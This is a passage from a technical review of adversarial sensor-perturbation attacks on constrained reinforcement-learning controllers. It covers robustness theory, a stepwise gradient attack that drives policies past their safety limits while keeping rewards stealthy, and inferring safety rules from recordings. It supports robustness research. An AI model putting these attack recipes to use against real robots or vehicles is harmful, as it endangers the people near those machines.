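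No memoryless policy is best from every state, either. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires staying regardless of the report. It would also have to beat "always stay" from state 1, which requires moving on at least one report. The adversary can send that same report in states 2 and 3, so no memoryless policy can meet both requirements.

This negative result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. A designer usually knows how often the robot starts in each state, and can instead look for the policy with the best worst-case average over starting states. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that such a policy exists when states and actions are finite. In the ring, "always stay" averages 66.7 if all three starts are equally likely, compared with 63.3 for staying with probability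 0.9, but it earns nothing if the robot always starts in state 1. This weaker goal suits constrained problems because the cost constraint already refers to a fixed distribution of starting states. The existence argument also applies to these problems if at least one policy is robustly feasible.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same ring to prove that it cannot. They also show that an optimal policy with memory exists for a fixed starting distribution. This policy forms a Nash equilibrium with some adversary, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

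Memory can still raise the guaranteed reward. For example, if the adversary cannot disguise a particular state, and that state always leads to the same next state, a policy with memory can identify the next state whatever the adversary reports. In the example with A and B, memory of past reports doesn't help. An adversary that swaps the labels still reports A half of the time, as accurate reports would, so the policy cannot distinguish swapped reports from accurate ones. To stay within budget in both cases, it can go no more than 20% of the time on average after either report. It could detect the swap only if it also observed its own costs or rewards.

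*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports the same two difficulties when transitions are uncertain but observations are accurate: the best policy may need memory, and there may be no policy that is best from every state.

Computing a good defence is also much harder than computing an attack. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when the adversary can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is very unlikely. Kaplowitz and colleagues' algorithm handles small games, and the Atari game Freeway when it looks 12 steps ahead. These are much simpler problems than controlling a walking robot with dozens of continuous readings.

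### Restricting which false observations count

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the missing optimum is a rare exception. They allow only false states that share their best action with the true one:

$$B^*(s) = \{\hat s\in B(s) : a^*(\hat s) = a^*(s)\}.$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest reward obtainable after action $a$ in state $s$. With this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal against the worst adversary. It is deterministic, needs no memory and is optimal from every state, so robustness does not reduce the reward.

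The result follows almost directly from the restriction, since an adversary that cannot change the best action cannot hurt a policy that always takes it. The important claim is that the restriction excludes very little. Li and colleagues prove that it matters only in states within $\varepsilon$ of a tie between two actions, or of a jump in $Q^*$. They estimate that these states make up roughly $\varepsilon^d$ of a $d$-dimensional state space. This is too optimistic in general, because ties form a surface where two regions with different best actions meet, and the volume within $\varepsilon$ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Still, agents trained with their method on four Atari games earned nearly the same reward with and without an attack.

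They also explain why agents produced by standard training are fragile even though the optimum they are trained toward is robust. In an example they construct, an estimate of $Q^*$ can have a tiny average error and give good actions in almost every state, yet every state has a harmful false observation within reach. Robustness in this example requires the *largest* error to be small, which standard training is not designed to ensure.

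This argument is less reassuring for constrained policies, because the robot can spend its time in a small share of the state space. The car that holds 1.48 under a limit of 1.5 spends the whole episode within 0.05 of the speed at which it has to change its behaviour. The theory also ignores costs. By reward alone, going is the best action in both A and B, so $B^*$ still allows the adversary to report B as A, which makes the policy exceed its budget. If the definition instead compared the constrained optimal policy's actions in each state, A and B would differ, and the restriction would ban every false report, leaving no observation errors to study in this example.

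### False observations as partial observability

A policy that receives false observations has no direct access to the true state. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) build their method on this fact in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*. If the adversary that falsifies the observations follows a fixed rule, possibly a random one, that rule gives the probability of each observation in each true state. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process. The policy keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

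Suppose the sensor in the example with A and B randomly reports the wrong state 10% of the time. After a report of A, the robot is in A with probability 0.9. The original policy, which always goes when the report is A and goes with probability 0.2 when it is B, now has a cost of 0.14, which is 40% over budget. A policy designed for this noise still always goes when the report is A, but goes with probability only 1/9 when it is B. This keeps the cost at the budget of 0.1 and gives a reward of about 0.66. Protecting against known random noise therefore lowers the reward from 0.7 to about 0.66, while protecting against every possible report lowers it to 0.3.

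Zhang and colleagues point out that the partially observable model cannot describe a worst-case adversary, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, while the worst report depends on the policy. If the adversary can adapt, the problem becomes a game in which one player sees the true state and the other sees only the reports. The partially observable model is easier to solve and suits measured sensor noise, but it is wrong for attackers or for faults whose pattern nobody has measured.

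### The feasibility guarantee and its condition

If the readings are continuous, the robust constraint covers infinitely many adversaries, but checking it requires only the one that causes the highest cost. Liu and colleagues state that if a policy's expected cost under this maximum-cost attack is within the cost limit, the policy is feasible under every adversary with the same perturbation limits. By definition, no other allowed adversary can cause a higher cost. Like the constraint, the guarantee covers only the average discounted cost.

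The corresponding result for the maximum-reward attack is weaker. If the policy stays within its cost limit under that attack, no allowed adversary can make it tempting, meaning that it gets more reward than the constrained optimum. But a policy can exceed its cost limit without being tempting if it gets little reward and violates the constraints often.

The guarantee holds only if the tested adversary is the worst one for the final policy. An approximate attack gives only a lower bound on the worst cost, so the true maximum may exceed the budget even when the measured cost does not. In practice, Liu and colleagues' attack scores each false report with the cost critic $Q_c$, which estimates future cost assuming that all later observations are accurate. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) explain for the reward version, in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*,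 that such a critic captures only the effect of one false report, not of a sequence.

A small example shows how much this can miss. A robot starts at 0 on a line of whole-number positions, and each step that ends more than 1 from 0 incurs a cost of 1. The policy moves the robot one place towards 0 based on its position reading, or keeps it still if the reading is 0. Readings can be wrong by up to 2. A single false reading at the start can move the robot only as far as 1 or −1, which incurs no cost, and if later readings are accurate, it returns to 0 on the next step. A perfect cost critic therefore scores every false reading at position 0 as harmless. If the attacker changes a reading only when the critic predicts that doing so will raise the cost, the measured cost is zero. The worst-case adversary reports −1 twice, which moves the robot to 1 and then to 2, and then reports 0 at every step,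 which keeps it at 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted cost is 99.

Liu and colleagues' proof has the same gap. They define the attack with the critic for accurate observations, but then treat the attack's cost as the solution of the worst-case equation, which requires a critic that accounts for later false reports. Errors in the learned critic and in the search for a report add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that a similar search in their own training method finds only a lower bound on the maximum, and that this bound can be far below the maximum.

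Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They trained policies against their maximum-cost attack on six tasks with a budget of 5, and average episode costs under that attack were between 0 and 3. Under the maximum-reward attack with the same radius, five of the six policies had costs between 5.3 and 13.5. These totals are undiscounted, so they do not prove that each policy exceeded its discounted budget, but a true maximum-cost attack would be unlikely to cause so much less cost than another attack. A reliable guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case cost, which a stronger attack cannot provide because it can only raise the lower bound.

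## Attacks that use the policy's own reward and cost estimates

An attacker has to plan over a whole episode to find the worst sequence of false observations. Most attacks on constrained policies solve a smaller problem. At each time step, they search for the observation within $\varepsilon$ of the true one that makes the policy choose the most harmful action. The attacker can score actions with the reward and cost critics.

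### One step of the attack

In true state $s$, the maximum-cost attack of Liu and colleagues reports

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The policy reads the false observation $\tilde s$, but the cost critic scores the resulting action in the true state $s$. This is a white-box attack, because the attacker computes gradients through both the policy's network and the critic's. The search runs as follows:

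1. Start with the true observation, $u = s$.
2. Compute the policy's action $\pi(u)$ and its score $Q_c(s,\pi(u))$.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to $u$. By the chain rule, this combines how the action changes with the observation and how the score changes with the action.
4. Move $u$ a small step in the direction that raises the score.
5. Project $u$ back into the allowed set. For a per-coordinate limit, this means clipping each $u_i$ to between $s_i-\varepsilon$ and $s_i+\varepsilon$.
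6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $u$ and the score barely change, then give $u$ to the policy.

The search starts again at the next time step. Liu and colleagues allow up to 200 rounds, but the search usually settles after a few and takes under 10 milliseconds. (Their appendix prints step 4 with a minus sign, which would lower the score.)

Suppose the robot from the speed-limit example is travelling at 1.48 m/s under a limit of 1.5 m/s, and its policy sets the throttle to 2 × (1.48 − reading). A lower reading increases the throttle, and the cost critic assigns a higher cost to more throttle, so the gradient points towards lower readings. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the search ends at a reading of 1.43 m/s. This sets the throttle to 0.1, and the robot accelerates towards its limit.

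Zhang and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of this attack, the critic scored the action in the false state. They found the attack more successful when the critic used the true state. In the example, the earlier version would score acceleration from 1.43, which is less risky than acceleration from 1.48.

### Four objectives

The **maximum-reward attack** is the same search with the reward critic $Q_r$ in place of the cost critic $Q_c$. In a tempting problem, the largest rewards come from policies that break the constraint, so the attacker can cause violations without a cost critic.

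The **maximum-action-difference attack** needs no critic of either kind. Zhang and colleagues designed it for ordinary reinforcement learning, because a critic may be poor or unavailable. It reports

$$\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For one normally distributed action with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals the squared change in the average action divided by $2\sigma^2$. Its gradient is zero at the true observation, where the two distributions are identical, so the search adds random noise to get started.

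Because the change is squared, its sign doesn't affect the score. With $\sigma = 0.1$, throttle changes of +0.1 and −0.1 both score 0.5. In the speed example, a reading 0.05 too low and one 0.05 too high are therefore equally good solutions, although only the low reading makes the robot exceed the speed limit.

Liu and colleagues' **adaptive** version applies the maximum-action-difference attack only in high-risk states:

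$$\nu_{\text{AMAD}}(s)=\begin{cases}\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) & \text{if } V_c^{\pi}(s)\ge\xi,\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the experiments, the threshold $\xi$ selects the 10% of states with the highest expected future cost $V_c^{\pi}(s)$. A wrong action is more likely to cause a violation in these states than in the middle of the safe region.

### Effectiveness and stealth

Liu and colleagues judge an attack $\nu$ by two differences:

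$$J_E = V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-V_c^{\pi}, \qquad J_S = V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-V_r^{\pi}.$$

The attack is *effective* if it raises the expected cost ($J_E > 0$) and *stealthy* if it doesn't lower the expected reward ($J_S \ge 0$). An attack can be effective without violating the constraint, for example by raising the expected cost from 0 to 1 when the budget is 5. The stealth condition rules out an attack that lowers the expected reward by even 1%, but allows any increase, however large.

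They defend the one-sided definition by arguing that operators usually set alarms for poor performance. A car that arrives late looks faulty, but one that arrives early may not. This argument is convincing when the danger is a collision, which operators can't detect until it happens. It is weaker for Run, where the extra reward comes from speeding and an operator with an independent speed sensor would see the violation directly.

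### Results on PPO-Lagrangian policies

Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with five random seeds for each of six tasks, and tested each policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The perturbation radius was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. Each cell gives the average episode reward, then the average episode cost:

| Task | No attack | Maximum action difference | Adaptive | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
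|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.16 | 501 / 0.04 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 / 0 | 351 / 48 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 265 / 42 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

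On Run, both critic-based attacks make the car violate the constraint on about 184 of 200 steps, and it probably spends the other 16 getting up to speed. The drone violates the constraint on 79 of the 100 steps in its shorter episodes. Going faster raises both the reward and the cost for both vehicles, so the two attacks lead to nearly the same behaviour.

The critic-based attacks are the most damaging in every task except the drone on Circle, where the plain action-difference attack causes a cost of 42, about twice as much as either critic-based attack. The adaptive version of the action-difference attack works better than the plain version for the car, but much worse for the drone on Run, where the cost drops from 48 to 1.8. A drone may need more consecutive wrong actions before it loses control than an attack on only a tenth of the states can cause.

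Stealth also depends on the task. The maximum-reward attack raises the reward in four of the six tasks, by 2% for the ant on Run and 24% for the ant on Circle. But it lowers the reward by a third for the car on Circle and by 83% for the drone on Circle, and an operator would notice either loss. The maximum-cost attack meets the definition of stealth only for the car on Run, although it lowers the reward by less than 2% in three other tasks.

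The maximum-reward attack cuts the drone's reward on Circle from 707 to 122, so its search did not find the maximum. An exact attack could never lower the expected reward, because it can always report the true observation. (The definition uses discounted rewards and the table gives undiscounted totals, but discounting can hardly explain a loss of that size.) The cost still rises in these tasks, but the theory of tempting policies cannot explain the increase, because the attacked policies earn less reward than before.

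Circle is harder to attack in this way because its reward depends on accurate steering. The reward is the robot's speed around the circle divided by 1 plus its distance from the circumference, so pushing the robot out of the safe strip in the wrong place can both violate the constraint and reduce the reward. On Run, by contrast, a robot that speeds down the corridor continues to receive reward.

### Other training methods

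The weakness is not peculiar to PPO-Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues attacked the car under three other methods. FOCOPS, like PPO, learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO also reuse older data. SAC-Lagrangian adds a bonus for random actions, with a weight that Liu and colleagues varied from 0.0001 to 0.1. CVPO first computes a better distribution of actions that meets the constraint, then trains the policy to imitate it. The cells again give reward and cost, and the SAC-Lagrangian rows use the largest bonus:

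| Method and task | No attack | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS, Run | 509 / 0 | 540 / 27 | 540 / 25 |
| FOCOPS, Circle | 304 / 0 | 287 / 31 | 383 / 49 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Run | 545 / 0.3 | 600 / 168 | 592 / 159 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Circle | 414 / 1.0 | 342 / 113 | 329 / 44 |
| CVPO, Run | 530 / 0.02 | 538 / 23 | 534 / 14 |
| CVPO, Circle | 412 / 0.02 | 311 / 98 | 330 / 52 |

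Every policy stays well within the cost budget of 5 without an attack and far exceeds it under attack. On Run, the size of the violation varies widely and roughly follows how fast the car normally drives. Reward on Run mostly measures distance covered. The PPO-Lagrangian car has the highest reward without an attack, 561, and the highest cost under attack. The FOCOPS car's reward is 9% lower, and its cost under attack is about a seventh as high. This fits the earlier explanation that distance from the speed limit matters more than unused budget, although the methods also differ in other ways.

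Extra randomness did not protect the SAC-Lagrangian policies. On Run, the policies trained with the largest bonus for random actions had the highest cost under both attacks. Those trained with the smallest bonus had the lowest cost, 42 under the maximum-cost attack and 15 under the maximum-reward attack, but they also earned less reward and varied more between runs.

### Why attacks that lower the reward often leave the cost low

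In ordinary reinforcement learning, an attacker tries to make the policy fail at its task, but a robot can fail safely. Liu and colleagues tried their reward-minimising attack on four of the six tasks, and the cost stayed low in all four. The attack reduced the reward by 11% for the car on Run, 23% for the drone on Run, 29% for the ant on Run and 64% for the ant on Circle. The ant on Run became safer, with its cost falling from 1.3 to 0.03.

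On Run, the obvious way to reduce the reward is to slow the robot down, which moves it away from the speed limit. Similarly, in the two-state example, always reporting B lowered the reward the most and added no violations.

The action-difference attack often has a similar effect, even though it ignores reward. In Liu and colleagues' videos of the car on Circle, this attack ruins the car's driving but doesn't push it past the safety boundaries. The car does cross a boundary when the adaptive version perturbs its observations only near one. The drone is again the exception, because on Run the plain attack raises its cost from 0 to 48 while its reward stays about the same. A large change of action with no particular direction can therefore be enough to make a less stable robot unsafe.

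In *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) generalise from these results and state that reward-minimising attacks can hardly reduce safety. This claim is too broad, because the four tasks they had tested leave out the car and the drone on Circle, the tasks where unsafe behaviour came with a large loss of reward. If hitting an obstacle both lowers a robot's reward and incurs cost, an attack that minimises reward may well make the robot less safe.

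### Why maximum reward can beat maximum cost

An exact maximum-cost attack would always cause the highest expected cost. Yet on PPO-Lagrangian policies, the maximum-reward attack causes nearly twice as much cost as the maximum-cost attack for the ant on Run, and more than twice as much for the car on Circle. Liu and colleagues call this surprising and take it as support for their theory of tempting policies. The theory explains why a reward attack can cause violations at all, but not why it would cause more cost than an attack aimed directly at cost.

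Both attacks are approximate because they rely on critics that estimate reward and cost for the unattacked policy. These estimates don't account for the effect of a sequence of false observations, and this error weakens the cost attack more.

Suppose a robot holds its measured speed at 1.40, under a limit of 1.5, and can change its speed by at most 0.02 per step. An attacker can shift its sensor reading by 0.15. One false reading can raise the speed to at most 1.42, so a perfect cost critic gives every action a cost of zero, as it did for the robot on a line of positions. The maximum-cost attack therefore has no gradient to follow.

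The reward critic does have a slope here, because a speed of 1.42 earns slightly more reward than 1.40. The maximum-reward attack lowers the reported speed by 0.15 at every step. The robot speeds up to 1.42, then 1.44, and passes the limit on the sixth step. It settles at 1.55, where every step is a violation. The same greedy method succeeds with the reward critic and fails with the cost critic because each small gain in reward is visible immediately, while the cost appears only after several false readings in a row.

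A learned cost critic is rarely exactly flat, but where the true differences in cost are tiny, its slope may be mostly estimation error. If the robot already operates close to its limit, a single wrong action can cause a violation, so the cost critic has a useful slope. That may be why the two attacks do equally well against the car on Run.

Liu and colleagues also tested weighted mixtures of the two objectives. On Circle, the pure maximum-cost attack gave the car a cost of 39, and the pure maximum-reward attack gave it a cost of 89. A mixture of three parts cost critic to one part reward critic gave 85. This may be because the cost critic is nearly flat over much of the safe region, so that even a small share of the reward critic determines the direction of the attack. It may also be because the reward critic's values are larger. The costs varied widely between episodes, with a standard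 deviation of about 41 for that mixture, and Liu and colleagues found no weighting that was consistently best.

They suggest that the ranking depends on the quality of the two critics, and their own results for other training methods support this. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO need good critics because they use $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ to improve the policy, whereas PPO-Lagrangian does not. The maximum-cost attack caused the higher average cost in all ten comparisons, which covered four settings of SAC-Lagrangian and one of CVPO, each on two tasks. Some of the gaps are small, and the policies differ as well as the critics, but the reversal is evidence against reward being inherently the better target.

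Fan and colleagues found that the cost critic on a physical robot was flat, meaning that its estimate hardly changed between observations within the perturbation radius. Following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. But this critic estimated the cost of a state, $V_c(s)$, rather than the cost of an action in a state, $Q_c(s,a)$, which can push an attack in the wrong direction. In the speed example, $V_c$ is higher for a reading of 1.53 than for 1.48, so the attack would supply 1.53, and the policy would respond by slowing down. Zhang and colleagues had warned about the same mistake with reward, because the value of the false state is not the value of the action the policy takes in response. The robot result is therefore good evidence that a cost critic can be flat, but weak evidence about the maximum-cost attack as Liu and colleagues define it.

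Zhang and colleagues also show that an attack using a poor critic can make a vulnerable policy look robust. When they attacked a simulated two-legged walker with the critic from its own training, its reward fell only from 4,620 to 4,589. They then trained a new critic on the finished policy's behavior, with a penalty that stopped small changes in action from causing large swings in the estimate. An attack with this critic and the same perturbation radius reduced the reward to 914.

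Even a better critic scores only one step at a time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* instead trains the adversary with reinforcement learning over whole episodes, so it can learn which false readings do harm many steps later. In two simulated running tasks, the attack with the specially trained critic made the robots stop, leaving them less than a tenth of their usual reward, while the learned adversary made them run backwards and earn large negative rewards. These experiments measured lost reward, not cost, but the method applies directly to cost if the adversary is rewarded with the policy's cost. Training the adversary requires running the policy many times but doesn't require its gradients, so this is one of several ways to [attack a controller with less inside knowledge](#).

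## Attacks that know less about the policy

The attacks described so far use the policy's gradients and usually its critics. An outsider would rarely have these but can train substitutes. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains an imitation of the policy, finds a false observation that misleads the imitation, and feeds it to the real policy. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that the observation also misleads the real policy.

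To cause violations, an attacker also has to know what counts as one. Three 2026 studies by overlapping teams assume the attacker knows progressively less about this. In the first, the attacker knows the exact safety rule.

### Safety rules with a score

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) states the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the speed is below 1.5". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine them, and operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) apply them to a stretch of time.

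Each statement has a robustness score, which is positive if the statement holds and negative if it fails. The size of the score shows by how much:

- "Speed below 1.5" scores 1.5 minus the speed.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

If a robot's speed goes from 1.40 to 1.48 to 1.52, the three scores are 0.10, 0.02 and −0.02. "Always below 1.5" therefore scores −0.02, the lowest of the three.

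The safety score helps an attacker because it changes before a robot incurs any cost. When the robot speeds up from 1.40 to 1.42, its cost stays at zero, but its score drops from 0.10 to 0.08.

Jiang and colleagues trained their main policies to maximise the score of a complete rule, without a cost budget. In PointGoal, a simple robot has to reach a goal without entering any of three hazards:

$$\Phi = F(d_g < r_g)\ \wedge\ G(d_c > r_c),$$

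where $d_g$ and $d_c$ are the distances to the goal and the nearest hazard, and $r_g$ and $r_c$ are their radii. In CarCircle, a car has to reach a set speed on a circular track without hitting a wall. Without an attack, both policies reached their goals in over 95% of runs and broke the safety rule in under 2%.

### Reversing the rule

At each time step, the attack first picks the harmful action that leads to the lowest safety score in the next state. It then searches within $\varepsilon$ for an observation that makes the policy choose that action, using gradient descent on the distance between the policy's action and the harmful one.

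The white-box version needs the robot's dynamics for the first part and the policy's gradients for the second. If the attacker doesn't know the dynamics, a second policy supplies the harmful actions. Jiang and colleagues train this second policy on the reversed rule, so it learns to become unsafe. If the attacker doesn't know the real policy, a substitute trained on the same task supplies the gradients. The black-box version uses both replacements, but the attacker still needs the exact rule, an environment to train in, and the ability to read and change every sensor.

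The table gives the share of 500 runs that had a violation at $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The last two tasks, positioning a motor and steering a bicycle, are standard control problems.

| What the attacker knows | PointGoal | CarCircle | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and dynamics (white-box) | 74.6% | 90.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Policy only | 62.4% | 32.6% | 41.2% | 38.6% |
| Dynamics only | 52.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 35.6% |
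| Neither (black-box) | 38.6% | 19.2% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Neither, best of three older attacks | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 23.0% |

Jiang and colleagues contrast the 90.4% on CarCircle with less than 17% for the older attacks. Most of that gap comes from access to the policy, which they did not give the older attacks. When neither had access, the new attack caused violations in 96 of 500 runs and the best older one in 84, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The black-box attack has a clear advantage on PointGoal, a smaller one on the bicycle, and almost none on the motor.

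The study also has no comparison with random noise, which *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes to check whether unstructured errors are enough to cause violations. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the 19.2% is due to the attack and how much random errors of the same size would cause. The white-box attack plans only one step ahead, so a fully informed attacker that planned further ahead might exceed 90.4%.

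The attack is stealthy only to a monitor that relies on the false observations. Each one must make the robot seem at least as close to its goal as it really is, so the monitor shows normal progress. Anyone watching the car itself would notice the problem, because the white-box attack at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ cut the share of CarCircle runs that reached their goal to 4.8%.

### Why lowering the reward often fails here

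Two of the three older attacks, all but the maximum-action-difference attack, try to lower the reward. These two do badly because the reward is the score of the whole rule, which is the lower of the goal score and the safety score. Suppose the robot is 3 metres outside its goal area and half a metre from the nearest hazard. Its goal score is −3, its safety score is 0.5, and its reward is −3. An attack can keep the reward low by keeping the robot away from its goal, but pushing the robot slightly closer to the hazard doesn't change the reward.

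Jiang and colleagues present the advantage of their own attack as a theorem. Their proof shows that the two kinds of attack have different targets, but it doesn't establish that either causes more violations. The proof refers to the experiments for that.

The advantage disappears in the Cart-Pole test, where falling over both breaks the safety rule and loses reward. The controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. For five seconds, the cart must stay within 0.4 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of vertical. Early in the run, the pole must also stay within 0.05 radians of vertical for a full second.

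With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 or 0.02, no attack had any effect. At 0.03, the controller still satisfied the rule in 54% of runs under the black-box reversed-rule attack, but in none under an adversary trained to lower its reward. These figures cover the whole rule, including the early balancing requirement, so they don't measure safety alone. Still, an attack that lowers the reward can be the more dangerous one when reward and safety coincide, and a safety test that includes only cost-raising attacks would miss that danger.

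### The same attacks on policies with a cost budget

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on policies from four constrained training methods: PPO-Lagrangian, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), CVPO and FOCOPS. They added the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, using a substitute critic that they had trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a violation at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, first on PointGoal and then on CarCircle:

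| Attack | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CVPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed rule, white-box | 72.6 / 65.8 | 67.4 / 56.4 | 80.4 / 55.2 | 71.8 / 58.8 |
| Reversed rule, policy only | 76.2 / 49.0 | 54.6 / 47.2 | 75.4 / 46.6 | 63.8 / 48.8 |
| Reversed rule, dynamics only | 22.4 / 33.8 | 31.8 / 26.4 | 22.6 / 25.8 | 31.6 / 27.4 |
| Reversed rule, black-box | 19.8 / 22.0 | 26.2 / 18.4 | 19.2 / 17.6 | 27.4 / 19.2 |
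| Maximum cost, substitute critic | 23.6 / 54.3 | 38.4 / 47.6 | 33.1 / 47.0 | 41.6 / 50.4 |
| Maximum reward, substitute critic | 20.9 / 22.2 | 32.0 / 24.0 | 29.3 / 24.2 | 29.8 / 28.1 |
| Learned reward-lowering adversary | 16.0 / 13.6 | 19.0 / 11.8 | 15.2 / 11.4 | 17.4 / 12.8 |

None of the four training methods protects the policy. Knowing the policy helps an attacker far more than knowing the dynamics. On PointGoal, an attacker who knows only the policy does about as well as one who knows everything, while one who knows only the dynamics does barely better than a black-box attacker.

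The maximum-cost attack with a substitute critic beats the black-box reversed-rule attack in 31 of the 32 combinations of task, training method and radius. On CarCircle it comes close to the white-box attack. These results suggest that an attacker can be effective without the victim's own cost critic, by using one trained on the same task. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, and their text compares their black-box attack only with the three older ones. The attacker may have known more than their term "black-box" implies, because the search also needs gradients through a policy and they mention a substitute only for the critic.

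They also conclude that reward-lowering attacks harm constrained policies more than policies trained on a rule's score, because a constrained policy's training objective subtracts a penalty for cost. The PointGoal results support this, since the learned adversary caused violations in 15% to 19% of the constrained policies' runs, compared with 6.8% of the rule-trained policy's. But on CarCircle the rates were about the same, at 11% to 14% for the constrained policies and 12% for the rule-trained policy.

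### Inferring the rule from recordings

An outside attacker may not know the exact safety limits. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes the safety rule as a template with the numbers left blank, then fills them in from recordings of the policy. For a robot circling between two walls, the template is "always keep $x$ between a lower and an upper limit".

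The recordings must include the cost at each step, so that the attacker can discard episodes with violations. An algorithm then looks for the tightest limits that every remaining episode satisfies. The algorithm loosens the current limits if an episode breaks them and otherwise tightens them, until almost no slack is left.

Fan and colleagues inferred limits of ±1.0086 from 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, compared with true walls at ±1. For a swimming robot, they inferred a speed limit of 0.2265 m/s, compared with a true limit of 0.2282 m/s, and sideways position limits of −0.936 and 1.013, compared with true limits of ±1.

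The method finds how far the policy goes, which matches the true limit only if the policy goes close to it. If the circling robot had never moved beyond ±0.7, the algorithm would have returned roughly ±0.7. The accurate results therefore suggest that these policies travel close to their limits, as the cars and drones on Run appeared to do.

The attack follows the same two steps as the reversed-rule attack, but it changes an observation only when the safety score is in the lowest tenth of its last 20 values. If the robot is moving steadily towards a wall, every score is a new low, so the attack changes every observation during the approach.

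The white-box attack raised the average episode cost on the circling task from 1.3 to more than 400 at a perturbation radius of 0.20. In a version of PointGoal with eight obstacles, it reduced the share of safe episodes from an already low 41% to 10%.

The evidence for the black-box attack is much weaker. Fan and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms random noise and two gradient-based attacks, and that it scales with the perturbation radius. Their own table of "attack efficiency" doesn't support either claim. These are its figures at the largest radius for each task:

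| Task | White-box | Policy only | Dynamics only | Black-box | Random noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling robot | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| PointGoal | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The black-box figures lie between 0.00 and 0.02 across all tasks and radii. They are never more than 0.02 above random noise and do not consistently increase with the radius. The gradient attack scores higher in only 6 of the 11 comparisons, even though it uses the real policy.

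The units of these figures are also unclear. Fan and colleagues define efficiency as average episode cost divided by the radius. For the white-box attack on the circling robot, that would be more than 400 divided by 0.20, or over 2,000, but the table lists 0.57. Attacks within a row can still be compared if the same unknown scaling applies to all of them.

Another problem is the maximum-cost attack, which scores at most 0.01 everywhere. Fan and colleagues describe it as gradient ascent on the *negative* of the critic's cost estimate, which would lower the expected cost. If their code does the same, the comparison is invalid.

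The circling task shows why the black-box attack fails. The policy that supplied the harmful actions was dangerous enough, with a cost of 861 in 1,000 steps when it drove the robot itself. The attack's efficiency was 0.50 with the real policy's gradients but only 0.01 with the substitute's. The substitute earned a reward of 56, compared with the real policy's 67, and had almost no cost, but two policies can perform similarly and still respond differently to small changes in their observations.

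Fan and colleagues trained the substitute to do the task safely under the inferred rule, without fitting it directly to the real policy's recorded actions. A substitute fitted to those actions might transfer better. On the other two tasks, the substitutes didn't perform like the real policies. The swimmer substitute had an episode cost of 162, compared with 3.7 for the real policy.

### Learning what a safe policy avoids

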